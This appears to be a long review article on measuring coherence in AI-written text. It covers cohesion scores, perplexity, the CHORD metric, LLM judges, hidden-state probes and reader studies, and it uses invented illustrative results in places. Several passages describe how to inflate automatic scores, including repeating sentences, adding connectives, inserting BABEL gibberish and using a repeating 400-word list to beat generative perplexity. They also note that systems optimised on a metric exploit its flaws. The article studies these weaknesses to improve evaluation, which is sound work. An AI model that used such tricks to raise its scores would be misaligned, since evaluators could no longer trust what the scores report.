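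Their simplest program used a neural network to check every pair of sentences in a story for contradictions. It could tell flawed stories from sound ones only 53 per cent of the time, and it almost never identified the sentences at fault. English students got 76 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet equalled them, but no model got above 61 per cent on a second set of stories averaging 2,703 words. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The sentence-pair program has a more lasting problem, because two sentences that conflict when read alone can be consistent in the story if something happened between them.

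One of their own examples makes this clear. In a fairy tale, a dragon is in a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary of the tale left out the waking, so a sleeping dragon chased a prince. The full version and the summary might read:

- The dragon was in a year-long sleep. His brothers woke the dragon. The dragon chased the prince.
- The dragon was in a year-long sleep. The dragon chased the prince.

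Both versions have local and global overlap scores of 1. A program that compares the sleep with the chase may report a contradiction in both, although only the second has one.

Ahuja and colleagues also used their best detector to compare models' retellings with the originals. It flagged 31 per cent of the original fairy tales and at least 45 per cent of the models' summaries. For retellings in a modern setting, it flagged 14 per cent of the originals and between 27 and 53 per cent of the models' versions. Some of these flags must be false alarms, given how often the detector erred on the test stories. False alarms can explain the whole difference only if they are much more common in the retellings. That is possible, because the detector sometimes flagged magic as a mistake, and magic seems more out of place in a modern setting than in a traditional fairy tale.

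### Contradictions that only some readers can see

The patient's two names contradict each other within the text. In another example from Li and colleagues, Lady Emily walks through Victorian London and takes out her iPhone. No earlier sentence contradicts this. A reader has to know that iPhones didn't exist then to notice the error, and a cohesion score doesn't take that fact into account.

de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, sorted such conflicts into two kinds. Their 25 pairs of short stories came mostly from psychology experiments, and the two stories in each pair were identical except for one passage. In 15 pairs, a character acts against an established trait, as when Mary, a vegetarian, orders a cheeseburger. In the other 10, an event conflicts with the setting, as when Tim wears faded jeans to a formal restaurant. The idea is that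 the first kind depends on the story and the second on general knowledge.

The division isn't entirely clean. To see that Mary's order contradicts her diet, a reader needs both the story's premise that she doesn't eat meat and the knowledge that cheeseburgers usually contain it. The same is true of the example with the bill and the wallet.

Ahuja and colleagues build this into their definition. The simplest version counts a statement in a story as an error if the other statements imply that it is false. The fuller version adds the beliefs of a reader, or of a community of readers, to those other statements, so two readers with different beliefs can disagree about whether a story has a plot hole and both be right under the definition. Genre matters too. A horse that talks to its owner is normal in a fairy tale, but in a modern retelling it is an error if no character reacts.

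A checker can easily know too little to judge a passage, as one of Li and colleagues' examples shows. A doctor picks up a stethoscope to measure a patient's blood pressure and then reads the pressure from "the display". The benchmark presents this as a mistake, and a stethoscope normally has no display, but doctors use one with an inflatable cuff to measure blood pressure. A nurse would probably accept the stethoscope and object only to the display, while someone who has never had their blood pressure taken might object to neither.

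In short texts, readers with the relevant knowledge are good at catching such conflicts. De Langis and colleagues describe a 1993 study by Jason Albrecht and Edward O'Brien, in which readers noticed immediately when a sentence conflicted with an earlier part of the story, even if it fitted the sentences just before it. Scores based on neighbouring sentences can't detect that kind of conflict. The novelists who missed 83 per cent of the planted errors were reading 200 stories in a row, so the two findings don't necessarily contradict each other. Together they suggest that an evaluator can't infer what readers will notice in a long report from what they notice in a single page.

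### Raising the score without improving the text

People can also produce these errors on purpose. Printing each sentence of the flood passage twice raises local overlap from 1/3 to 4/7, since most sentences share a noun with their own copy. Adding *therefore* to 30 sentences of a 1,200-word essay with 18 connectives raises the incidence of connectives from 15 per 1,000 words to 39, whether or not those sentences follow from the ones before them.

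Barla and de Berardinis set an upper limit of 0.65 on similarity for their museum stories, which excludes exact copies but not near copies. If two sentences each have eight distinct content words and share six of them, their similarity is 6/10, below the limit. A story that changes only two of these eight words from one sentence to the next would still earn a link every time.

*Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues, 2020) tested five essay-scoring programs. These programs predict an overall grade rather than measure cohesion, but like cohesion metrics, they work from the text alone. The researchers repeated, shuffled and deleted sentences, and added song lyrics, excerpts from speeches or unrelated facts, changing up to a quarter of an essay's length. Adding unrelated material raised the scores on average. One program raised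 an essay about a grateful family memoir from 2 to 3 out of 4 after the researchers inserted sentences about aerobic exercise. The same program gave an essay about a thirsty cyclist the full 3 points both before and after they shuffled its sentences.

Human raters always gave the altered essay a lower score than the original, typically by 3 or 4 points on a ten-point scale. The programs lowered their scores by at most 2 points and sometimes raised them by 1. The researchers told the raters the original's score, which may have encouraged them to look for damage, but that can't explain why the programs' scores went up.

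Kabra and colleagues also submitted gibberish from BABEL, a program that Les Perelman wrote to expose flaws in essay scorers. BABEL takes three keywords and produces sentences such as "Society will always foretell time", joined with expressions like *instead of* and *despite the fact that*. On a scale from 0 to 60, the five programs gave one of these essays 53, 53, 44, 41 and 19. The 19 came from SkipFlow, which was designed to track how the parts of an essay relate to each other. This result is consistent with the idea that modelling those relations helps, though a single essay is weak evidence.

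One of the two scores of 53 came from a scorer designed to detect other tricks. *Automated Essay Scoring based on Two-Stage Learning* (2019) found that ordinary scorers did poorly when the test set included essays with shuffled sentences. Its system therefore had one component to detect shuffled essays and another to detect off-topic ones, and it gave most of these essays very low scores. BABEL's essays have a different fault, and training a scorer against known tricks, though useful, doesn't guarantee that it will catch new ones.

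Some uses of perplexity have the same problem. Developers of diffusion language models, which produce a whole text by refining it in steps instead of writing from left to right, usually report generative perplexity. They have the new system generate texts and then measure how predictable an older model, typically GPT-2, finds them. Lower is supposed to be better. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show what this rewards by splitting the score into two parts:

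$$\log(\text{generative perplexity}) = \frac{1}{L}\left[H(G) + D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,R)\right]$$

*G* is the distribution of texts that the new system generates, *R* is the scoring model's distribution over texts, and *L* is the length of a text. *H*(*G*) measures how varied the generated texts are, and the second term measures how far *G* departs from *R*. A system can therefore lower its score by writing either more realistic or less varied text. It gets the lowest possible score by always producing the text to which the scoring model assigns the highest probability.

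Researchers know about this weakness, so they also report each text's entropy, which measures how evenly it uses different words. Franca and Tong beat both checks by repeating a list of the 400 most common words and punctuation marks in a corpus, in the same order, until the text was long enough. In the table, MAUVE measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of human ones, with 1 as the best score.

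| Source | Generative perplexity | Entropy | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human web text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| Plaid, a diffusion model | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 |
| Repeating list of 400 items | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |

The list has lower perplexity than Plaid, and its entropy is higher than that of human writing because it uses all 400 items equally often. On another corpus, a repeating list of 64 items had a perplexity of 29.4, while real text had 56.9. Preferring predictable text can therefore penalise normal human writing, as it would the human picture stories that Ilinykh and colleagues studied.

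MAUVE detects the repeating list because it compares the output with human text instead of measuring a single property. A cohesion score makes no such comparison, so it could rate the list highly. If someone divided the list into paragraphs of 400 items, every paragraph would contain the same words, and word overlap between paragraphs would be perfect.

These weaknesses matter more once a developer optimises for the score. Laban and colleagues cite earlier work on summarisation in which systems trained directly on an evaluation metric exploited its flaws. Training a model to increase local overlap would reward repeated nouns whether or not they helped readers follow the text. Generating a hundred drafts and keeping the highest-scoring one has a similar but weaker effect, since that draft may just be the most repetitive.

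## Can scorers built on language models supply the missing knowledge?

A word count contains no facts about football, so it can't account for the fact that offside cancels a goal. Language models learn from huge collections of text that include match reports, recipes and restaurant scenes, and a scorer built on a model can use what it has learned. To build such scorers, researchers measure how predictable a text is to the model (the text's likelihood), compare the vectors the model computes while processing the text (the model's hidden states), or ask the model to rate the text, which makes it an LLM judge.

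All three can detect failures that overlap counts miss. But most of the evidence comes from short texts, and it is rarely clear whose knowledge the scorer applies.

### How predictable is the text?

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, based on the words so far. The surprisal of the word that actually comes next is

$$\text{surprisal}(w_i) = -\log_2 P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

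A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal, so predictable text has low perplexity.

After "The waiter brought the bill", the sentence "Ana had left her wallet at home" should be far more predictable to a good language model than a sentence about a heron's bill. Overlap ranked the heron sentence higher. The model can also use the surrounding words to tell the two meanings of *bill* apart, which LSA can't do.

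De Langis and colleagues tested likelihood on their 25 pairs of stories. For each pair, they measured the perplexity of one critical sentence, such as one in which Mary orders a cheeseburger, after a passage that makes her a vegetarian and after one that doesn't. On average, the sentence was less predictable in the incoherent story for all six models. Perplexity separated the two versions with an accuracy of 69 to 88 per cent, depending on the model.

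However, the researchers knew which sentence to measure. When the critical sentence conflicted with a character's traits, its perplexity under Llama 3.1 70B rose from 6.3 to 11.7. If that sentence has 15 words and the rest of a 300-word story is unaffected, the whole story's perplexity rises by about 3 per cent. In a 5,000-word report, the rise would be about 0.2 per cent, which a small difference in topic or style could easily hide.

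Likelihood also retains some of overlap's bias towards repeated words. Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, studied coherence illusions, in which a text seems coherent because an earlier word happens to match a later one. They used short Dutch stories from reading experiments. In one set, Megan eats one piece of fruit and does not eat another, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple:

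| Megan ate | Megan did not eat | Does "again" make sense? | Surprisal of *apple* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yellow apple | A green apple | Yes | Lowest |
| A yellow apple | A green pear | Yes | Second lowest |
| A yellow pear | A green apple | No | Second highest |
| A yellow pear | A green pear | No | Highest |

Across 36 such sets, all ten models tested gave this order. *Apple* was more predictable to the models when the sentence made sense, as it should be. But mentioning an apple that Megan did not eat also made *apple* more predictable, even when *again* made no sense.

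People show the same effect. In the original experiments, Dutch readers processed the incoherent sentence more easily if the matching word had appeared earlier. For the two models that Takmaz and colleagues compared with eye-tracking data, surprisal predicted how long readers looked at the critical words. Likelihood may therefore be a reasonable measure of how smoothly a text reads, but it is a worse measure of whether readers have understood the text, since someone who falls for the illusion may believe that Megan ate two apples.

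Likelihood also favours predictable writing, as with the picture stories Lappin discusses, and the bias can be extreme when a model scores its own output. In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, GPT-2-large assigned a perplexity of 6.7 to its own text and 18.9 to human web text.

Li and colleagues used probabilities in a more promising way, to measure how uncertain a model was while it wrote. In stories by two Qwen models, passages with contradictions had higher entropy than the text as a whole, meaning the model spread its probability over more possible next words. An evaluator could therefore check high-entropy passages first. High entropy alone is not a fault, because a writer often has many good ways to continue.

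(Some papers report a "coherence" score that has little to do with any of this. Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, explain that in research on how models choose their next word, "coherence" measures the similarity between a prompt and its continuation. A continuation can stay close to the prompt's subject and still contradict it.)

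### CHORD compares whole collections of text

The same paper that scored GPT-2's output introduced a metric called CHORD in September 2026. CHORD uses the hidden states of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and works as follows:

1. The program puts a passage into a prompt that begins "This paragraph:" and ends "considering its coherence and ordering of its ideas, means in one word:".
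2. The model processes the prompt but doesn't write the word. The program takes the vector of 5,120 numbers that the model has computed at the last position, three layers from the end.
3. The program repeats this for a set of generated passages and a set of human ones, then measures how far apart the two sets of vectors are.

The prompt is meant to concentrate information about coherence in that last vector. To compare two vectors, CHORD uses a similarity that is 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

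$$k(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here *σ* is the median distance between human passages. If *G* is the generated set and *H* the human set, the score is

$$\text{CHORD} = \bar{k}_{GG} + \bar{k}_{HH} - 2\,\bar{k}_{GH}$$

where each bar is an average over pairs of passages. If all three averages are 0.6, the two sets are indistinguishable and the score is 0. If the average between the sets drops to 0.5, the score is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.0, or 0.2.

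The score therefore describes a collection of texts. An evaluator could use it to compare two models, given several hundred outputs from each, but not to identify which individual report is hard to follow.

The test of CHORD used 500 passages of 100 to 400 words from web pages, Wikipedia and Reddit, damaged in nine ways. As a control, a language model paraphrased sentences without changing the claims. Any edit moves the vectors somewhat, so a useful metric has to respond more to damage than to harmless rewording.

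The table shows results for the heaviest damage of each kind. Each figure is the number of standard deviations by which the damaged set differs from the human reference set, beyond the usual difference between two sets of human passages. The last column shows results for an LLM judge that used the same Qwen model to rate each passage from 0 to 10.

| Change to the passages | CHORD | GPT-2 perplexity | LLM judge |
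|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect reversed | 25.6 | 0.8 | 9.5 |
| Contradictions added | 84.3 | 1.1 | 16.2 |
| Sentences that don't follow | 331 | 0.5 | 26.0 |
| Sentences off the topic | 79.7 | 1.8 | 16.9 |
| Sentences reordered | 358 | 7.4 | 28.1 |
| Words reordered | 740 | 46.9 | 40.0 |
| Sentences repeated | 857 | 62.4 | 42.6 |
| Sentences from diffusion models mixed in | 1,150 | 62.4 | 49.0 |
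| Sentences from other documents mixed in | 1,082 | 35.9 | 53.0 |
| Paraphrase (control) | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

CHORD responded far more strongly to contradictions (84.3) than to paraphrase (6.0). GPT-2 perplexity responded slightly less to contradictions (1.1) than to paraphrase (1.4), so it couldn't detect them. It also missed reversed causes, sentences that don't follow and changes of topic. CHORD detected all nine kinds of damage at this severity, but it missed two of the twelve conditions in which a model damaged one, two or three sentences per passage.

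The judge also detected all nine, as did a second judge that used a published coherence rubric. CHORD's larger figures mean that it separates damaged and intact collections more clearly relative to chance variation, not that its hidden states contain knowledge the judge can't use. The first judge also hardly reacted to paraphrase, and it scores each passage separately.

Much of the damage was cruder than a current model's likely mistakes. In one example, a sentence about a suicide ends with "but the moon is made of green cheese". The labels are also imprecise. The paper's example of reversing cause and effect changes "opt out" to "opt in", which reverses a choice rather than cause and effect.

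The test also only partly measures whether scorers have the missing knowledge. To catch a contradiction between two sentences in the same passage, a scorer has to understand both sentences, but often not much else. None of the nine categories specifically covers mistakes like Lady Emily's iPhone, which depend on outside knowledge.

Still, the choice of model matters. With the coherence prompt, Qwen3.5-27B detected 38 of 40 conditions across all levels of damage. GPT-2-XL detected 2, and in 27 conditions it responded more strongly to paraphrase than to damage. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because a Qwen model about half the size of GPT-2-XL detected 20. The newer models may contain more knowledge, follow the prompt better, or both.

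CHORD also ranked eight versions of GPT-2, which differed in size and in how they chose each word, by how well their text made sense. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking, which means the two differed only in the order of one neighbouring pair. GPT-2 perplexity is a poor detector of contradictions but still reached 0.88, so a metric could mostly rank these systems without detecting contradictions well. Two current models may differ much less in quality than the smallest and largest GPT-2.

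Long reports are harder to score. CHORD's tests cut each text to at most 512 tokens, about 400 words. A 5,000-word report would make about thirteen pieces of that length, and two statements that contradict each other on pages 3 and 15 would be in different pieces. The model could process longer pieces, but then a single vector would have to reflect one contradiction among hundreds of sentences.

### Detecting a problem without reporting it

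De Langis and colleagues found signs that information about incoherence fades as a model processes more of a text. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from hidden states, to tell the incoherent stories from the coherent ones, and applied them at the end of the critical sentence and again at the end of the story. Separately, they asked each model to rate the stories' coherence from 1 to 7, using 30 variations of the prompt.

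| Model | Probe, critical sentence | Probe, end of story | Rating, coherent | Rating, incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 82% | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96% | 82% | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 84% | 63% | 6.17 | 5.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 67% | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B (reasoning) | 85% | 60% | 6.17 | 5.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 68% | 6.63 | 6.61 |

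The probes were at least 80 per cent accurate at the critical sentence, but three of the models rated coherent and incoherent stories almost the same. The paper gives the largest rating gap as 1.66 points, for Llama 3.1 70B, although the averages in its table differ by 1.86. Even that model gave the incoherent stories an average rating above 4, the neutral point.

Having the models reason before answering helped inconsistently and sometimes produced false alarms. Qwen3 8B, for instance, flagged it as odd that a character called Bill exercised before and after his walks.

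The researchers trained the probes on labelled stories and specified where to apply them. The models had neither advantage when they rated a story, so the probes' results don't show that the models knew about the problem and failed to report it. The probes may also have detected unexpectedness, which is simpler than incoherence. De Langis and colleagues point out that an incoherent event is usually unexpected, but so is a good plot twist.

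Newer models show a similar gap. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 rate 1,600 news summaries that three experts had also rated. On coherence, the models' chance-corrected agreement with the experts was 0.50 and 0.59. Probes that used a few dozen features of the models' hidden states reached 0.68 for both.

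Part of this improvement could come from the probes learning how strict the three experts were, since the probes trained on 1,280 of the experts' ratings while the judges had only a rubric. Adjusting the judges' scores with the same ratings would make the comparison fairer. On whether a summary contradicted its source, Gemma's own ratings agreed with the experts better than the probe's did (0.64 against 0.56).

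Probes require access to a model's hidden states. Companies that sell access to closed models usually provide only the output, so evaluators who use those models as judges have to rely on the models' ratings.

### Do LLM judges agree with people?

LLM judges are better at ranking systems than at rating individual texts. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents that talk with a user, an LLM judge and people rated 360 whole dialogues on a three-point scale. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence. But when people rated one system's coherence significantly higher than another's, the judge ranked the two systems in the same order 84.3 per cent of the time.

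Averaging explains much of this. With 30 dialogues per system, a rating that is too high for one dialogue can cancel out one that is too low for another. But averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias toward one system's style, because that bias raises the system's ratings in most dialogues. Haldar and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges' decisions depended on style, the order of the candidates and whether the judge had generated a candidate itself.

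A judge's scores also mean little as absolute values. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) compared five models' one-sentence interpretations of teachers' remarks. Of the judge's five metrics, coherence agreed best with the models' average human ratings, but the scores differed substantially in size from those people gave. The researchers recommend using judges to eliminate weak models rather than to replace human raters. In the CHORD experiments, the judge gave human web text an average of only 3.96 out of 10, perhaps because the samples ran separate documents together.

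The best language-model judges come close to individual human raters when rating stories, though those raters often disagree with each other. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash and three people rated 200 stories on four criteria. The model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.44 with the median of the three people's ratings, while each person's ratings had an average correlation of 0.40 with the median of the other two. This comparison slightly favours the model, because a median of three ratings is usually more reliable than a median of two. The model's correlation was lowest (0.34) for whether a story was logical, which is probably the criterion closest to coherence.

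*Spoiler Alert* (2026) tested a judge that decided whether a predicted ending matched a story's actual ending. Overall, the judge agreed with individual people less than they agreed with each other (0.26 against 0.40), but on long stories it agreed with their consensus more than they agreed with each other. However, the consensus left out cases where the two people disagreed, which makes agreement easier. Matching an ending is also a narrower task than judging whether a whole story is coherent.

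*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence on LLM evaluators mixed and dependent on the task. It describes NovelCritique, a judge with 8 billion parameters that Yang and Jin trained on readers' reviews in 2025. NovelCritique's ratings of book-length stories agreed with people's ratings better than those of GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model, so training on readers' reviews of long books may help more than size does.

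The best models of late 2026 would probably do better than the judges named here, which are older or smaller. Still, a judge's agreement with readers on a sentence or short summary is a poor predictor of their agreement on a long report. Li and colleagues' purpose-built checker missed nearly half of the planted errors, and a judge's score can't reflect a contradiction that the judge misses. Comparing a current frontier model's ratings of 5,000-word reports with readers' ratings would be a much more direct test.

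### Whose knowledge does the scorer apply?

Even a scorer that noticed every detail would have to determine which ones were normal. De Langis and colleagues found that models seemed to respond more to violations of a setting, such as jeans in a formal restaurant, than to violations of a character's traits, such as Mary's cheeseburger. They suggest that models rely more on general knowledge of the world than on what the story has established. A scorer built on such a model would apply that general knowledge even where the story had established something different.

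The evidence is weaker than it looks. Across the 18 original story pairs, Llama 3.1 70B's average perplexity rose by 15.3 for setting violations and 5.4 for trait violations. But the setting sentences were less predictable to begin with, so the relative increases were almost the same, at 96 and 86 per cent. Two of the six models had a larger relative increase for traits. The probes did generally separate the setting stories better, though there were only ten setting pairs.

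De Langis and colleagues also report that people show no such difference. Their evidence is that readers spent about the same time on the critical sentences of both kinds (1.97 and 1.91 seconds). That comparison doesn't measure how much a violation slowed readers, so people could still be more sensitive to one kind than to the other.

Fairy tales provide clearer examples of misapplied expectations. The models that Ahuja and colleagues tested sometimes flagged magic as a contradiction, and sometimes did the same when a character was bluffing or only pretending to be nice. People rarely made these mistakes and mostly erred by overlooking details. A reader who knows the genre has a formal schema that allows talking horses, but these models didn't always apply it.

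CHORD measures a text's distance from a chosen collection of human writing, which makes one source of its expectations explicit. A text can be far from the web pages, Wikipedia articles and Reddit posts in that collection because it is incoherent or because it follows other conventions. An essay with the turn that Hinds described in Japanese prose might score badly even if Japanese readers found it easy to follow. The CHORD paper warns that the metric may reflect biases in the model and the reference texts, and it leaves multilingual tests to future work.

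There is little direct evidence on which culture's schemata an LLM judge applies. Researchers could write many pairs of letters like Steffensen's wedding letters, have Indian and American readers rate them, and check which group's ratings a judge predicts better. The judge's ratings might match the Americans' on both kinds of letter. If the judge has enough information about Indian weddings, it might instead rate both kinds as perfectly clear and match neither group.

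Too much knowledge is a problem for a scorer. Language models have probably encountered Bransford and Johnson's washing passage many times, together with its title and an explanation. A scorer may therefore rate it as easy to follow, although listeners who didn't know the topic could not follow it. A scorer that knows about offside, heart disease and Indian weddings can fill gaps that would confuse many readers. If the same model wrote the report, it may fill those gaps with the associations it relied on when writing, much as people do when they reread their own prose.

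Human ratings depend on who gives them, so they aren't a neutral standard for correcting this. Crowd workers also rated the news summaries that Haldar and colleagues used, and they treated the four criteria as almost interchangeable, while the experts distinguished between them. On fluency, the crowd's agreement with the experts was −0.39, worse than chance. A judge that matched the experts perfectly would therefore disagree with the crowd. NovelCritique has a similar limitation, since its standard for a good story comes from people who write reviews.

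With a fixed prompt, a language model gives the washing passage the same expected rating whoever the listener is. Like a cohesion score, that rating can't be right for both groups of listeners. Asking the model again doesn't help, even if the prompt changes slightly. De Langis and colleagues varied the wording and punctuation of the request across 30 prompts for each story, but every rating was still based on the same knowledge.

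## How can an evaluation take account of what the reader knows?

An evaluator can avoid giving a text the same score for every reader by first deciding who the reader is and then judging whether the text suits that person. Cohesion indices are easiest to justify for this use, because they only need to show whether the text has as many cohesive links as someone has decided this reader needs, not measure its coherence.

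### Checking a text against a described reader

Linh Huynh and Danielle McNamara tried to account for readers' knowledge in two 2025 studies. In one, *GenAI-Powered Text Personalization* (June 2025), they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1, Gemini Pro 1.5 and ChatGPT to adapt ten science texts for four hypothetical readers, including a 25-year-old with a strong background in science and engineering and a student with dyslexia who knew a lot of science. The prompt asked for more background for readers who knew little and more depth for those who knew a lot, but it didn't mention cohesion. They then scored the 160 adapted texts with the Writing Analytics Tool, a program whose sentence cohesion index reflects connectives and repeated ideas.

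Huynh and McNamara wanted to give skilled, knowledgeable readers the least cohesive texts, which would require them to make inferences, but these readers got the most cohesive ones. The researchers then wrote a fuller prompt for Gemini, in which they told it to act as a cognitive scientist, gave test scores for each reader and attached research papers on cohesion and knowledge. With this prompt, cohesion changed in the intended direction.

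In November, Huynh and McNamara (2025), in *Natural Language Processing as a Scalable Method for Evaluating Educational Text Personalization*, used the fuller prompt with all four models on ten science and ten history texts, which produced 320 adaptations. The average scores were:

| Described reader | Cohesion, plain prompt (June) | Cohesion, fuller prompt (November) | Words per sentence (November) |
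|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, high knowledge | 55.0 | 32.9 | 18.6 |
| Skilled, low knowledge | 50.3 | 54.8 | 14.8 |
| Less skilled, high knowledge | 40.9 | 55.8 | 14.6 |
| Less skilled, low knowledge | 48.8 | 60.5 | 13.5 |

This is a sensible use of an index. Without recruiting anyone, the researchers learned that the texts didn't match their plan and could fix the prompt.

But the plan may be wrong. In O'Reilly and McNamara's 2007 experiment, which both papers cite in support, only less skilled readers with high knowledge did better with the less cohesive text. That result implies that the third reader in the table should get the fewest links, as happened with the plain prompt. The researchers may have corrected texts that already suited their readers. The June pattern could also be due to chance, since the standard deviations within each group were between 24 and 33 points. We can't tell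 from the index which plan is right, because that depends on what real readers understand.

Neither study involved real readers. Huynh and McNamara acknowledge that they didn't test comprehension, but argue that earlier research had shown that such indices strongly predict it. The fourth-grade experiment gives less reason for confidence in the indices, since revising the science texts increased their overlap but didn't help the children answer more questions.

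The November scores mostly show that the models could follow the theory in the prompt, though they did so unevenly. The described reader accounted for about 75 per cent of the variation in how sophisticated the vocabulary was, but only 15 per cent of the variation in cohesion. Connectives made up about one word in twenty for every reader. The least prepared reader got shorter sentences, so that reader's texts had about 0.7 connectives per sentence, against 0.9 for the most prepared reader. The higher cohesion scores presumably came from repetition rather than from connectives such as *because*.

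The ranking of the models also changed between June and November. Claude's texts went from the least cohesive (30.4) to the most cohesive (63.4), while Llama's went from the most cohesive (60.9) to the least (41.6). However, the prompt and some of the source texts had changed, and each model adapted each text only once per reader.

### Preferences are not comprehension

Marco and colleagues combined five existing datasets of real readers' judgements, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, including the entity and embedding scores. For each reader, they trained a classifier to predict which of two stories that reader would rate higher, and recorded which features it relied on most.

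The readers fell into two groups. The important features for the first group, mostly people without literary training, included sentence length, grammatical complexity, varied vocabulary and ease of reading. Those for the second group, mostly critics and professional writers, included the range of topics, varied sentence lengths, rhetorical devices and changes of mood. Similarity between neighbouring sentences also mattered for the second group, but the human stories they favoured scored lower on it.

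A good reason not to average over all 101 readers is that 68 were business students, whose preferences would dominate an average that gave each reader equal weight. Readers preferred the model's text in 58 per cent of comparisons in the business students' dataset, while expert readers preferred it in 2 per cent in the dataset with stories from *The New Yorker*.

However, the two groups read different kinds of text. The business students compared film synopses of about 80 words, half written by a small language model and half by ordinary writers. The experts compared a magazine's published fiction with stories by chatbots. Because the experts nearly always preferred the human story, any feature that distinguished the two kinds of story would help predict their choices, whether or not they cared about it. To separate the effect of the reader from the effect of the text, both groups would have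 to rate the same stories.

The study did not measure what its readers knew or how much they understood, and its "experts" are simply people who work in literature. A critic and a business student may both follow a synopsis perfectly and disagree about whether it is good. A preference vote may therefore not show whether readers can follow a text, which someone choosing a model to write reports on flood defences needs to know.

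### Predicting what laypeople understand

*Coherence and comprehensibility* (Cohen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared automated coherence scores with readers' answers to multiple-choice questions about short biomedical texts, some of which had revisions meant to make them easier. Scores derived from language models were significantly associated with how well laypeople understood the texts. The revisions improved readers' understanding and raised the scores from the best-performing models.

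This is more useful evidence for an evaluator than agreement with essay ratings, because it connects a score to what people understood. The conditions also favored the scores, because most laypeople lack much the same background in biomedicine, so one score per text can be fairly accurate for all of them. The same scores might predict a nurse's understanding much less well. The revisions may also have made the vocabulary easier, and that may have helped readers instead of better links. Because the researchers tried a range of measures, the best ones probably performed somewhat better than they would on new texts.

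Testing health texts with their intended readers is an old idea. In 2011, Arnott Smith, Hetzel and colleagues set out in *Beyond Readability* to study how the characteristics of these texts affect consumers' understanding. But some evaluations of language models still don't test readers' understanding. *Evaluation of Five Large Language Models for Parental Education in Pediatric Anesthesia* used six readability formulas as proxies for lay comprehension, including Flesch-Kincaid, which usually gives a text a worse score when cohesive links are added.

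In *Simplifying radiology reports with large language models*, 21 laypeople rated how understandable the reports were. The average ratings were 4.1 to 4.4 for three models' simplified versions and 1.5 for the originals. Participants with a degree gave an average rating of 3.70, and those without one gave 3.33. This gap is larger than any gap between the models, though with so few people it could be chance (p = 0.073). Graduates might also just give higher ratings to everything, which wouldn't affect the choice of model. A difference in how the two groups rank the models would affect it, but checking for one requires a separate score for each model from each group.

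### A test with two groups of readers

Suppose a town council wants to choose between two models that write long reports on flood defences. Engineers and residents will both read them. An evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Before anyone reads a report, test what they know about the subject. The test should cover facts that a report is likely to rely on without stating. It is better to do this a few days in advance, because the questions may remind readers of things they wouldn't otherwise have thought of.
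2. Make a second version of each report that has more explicit links but no new facts.
3. Give a random half of the residents a one-page briefing on the subject, then assign the versions at random within each half. This varies knowledge and cohesion separately.
4. Ask questions that require inferences as well as questions about single statements.
5. Report the scores for each group of readers, and for each version, before averaging anything.

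A job title is a poor substitute for the knowledge test, since some residents know a great deal about the river and some engineers specialise in bridges. The briefing matters because engineers and residents differ in many ways besides what they know about floods. If residents with the briefing do better than residents without it, knowledge is the likely reason. The evaluator should also measure reading skill, which changed who benefited from added links in the 2007 experiment.

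The questions need the most care. Measuring only recall can miss important effects, as it did with the reverse cohesion effect in 1996. A good question for a long report might require a fact from page 3 and another from page 15. The evaluator should write the questions from the source files before seeing either report, since questions based on one report would favour it. If a report omits a fact, readers will miss the question for a reason that has little to do with coherence. The evaluator can score omissions separately and compare the reports on questions that can be answered from either one. A few people should also try the questions without reading anything, to identify those they can answer from general knowledge.

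Reading time also affects comprehension scores. In *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2026), people had 30, 60 or 90 seconds to read a short text. They answered 59 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly with 30 seconds and 83 per cent with 90, and they went back to earlier words more often when they had more time. Two reports could therefore get equal scores only because readers spent twice as long working out one of them.

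Here are some invented results for the original versions of two reports. The scores are average numbers of correct answers to 12 inference questions, for residents without the briefing and for engineers:

| Report | Residents | Engineers | Local overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | 8.5 | 0.6 |
| B | 5.0 | 10.0 | 0.4 |

Residents understand A better, by 3 questions, while engineers understand B better, by 1.5. Local overlap ranks A first for everyone. If residents make up a share *p* of the readers, A's average lead is

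$$3p - 1.5(1-p) = 4.5p - 1.5$$

so A wins if more than a third of the readers are residents. An evaluator who recruited equal numbers would report 8.25 for A and 7.5 for B, and recommend A. But if four-fifths of the council's actual readers are engineers, the averages are 8.4 for A and 9.0 for B. Giving each group the report it understands better would raise the average to 9.6, an option that a single ranking hides.

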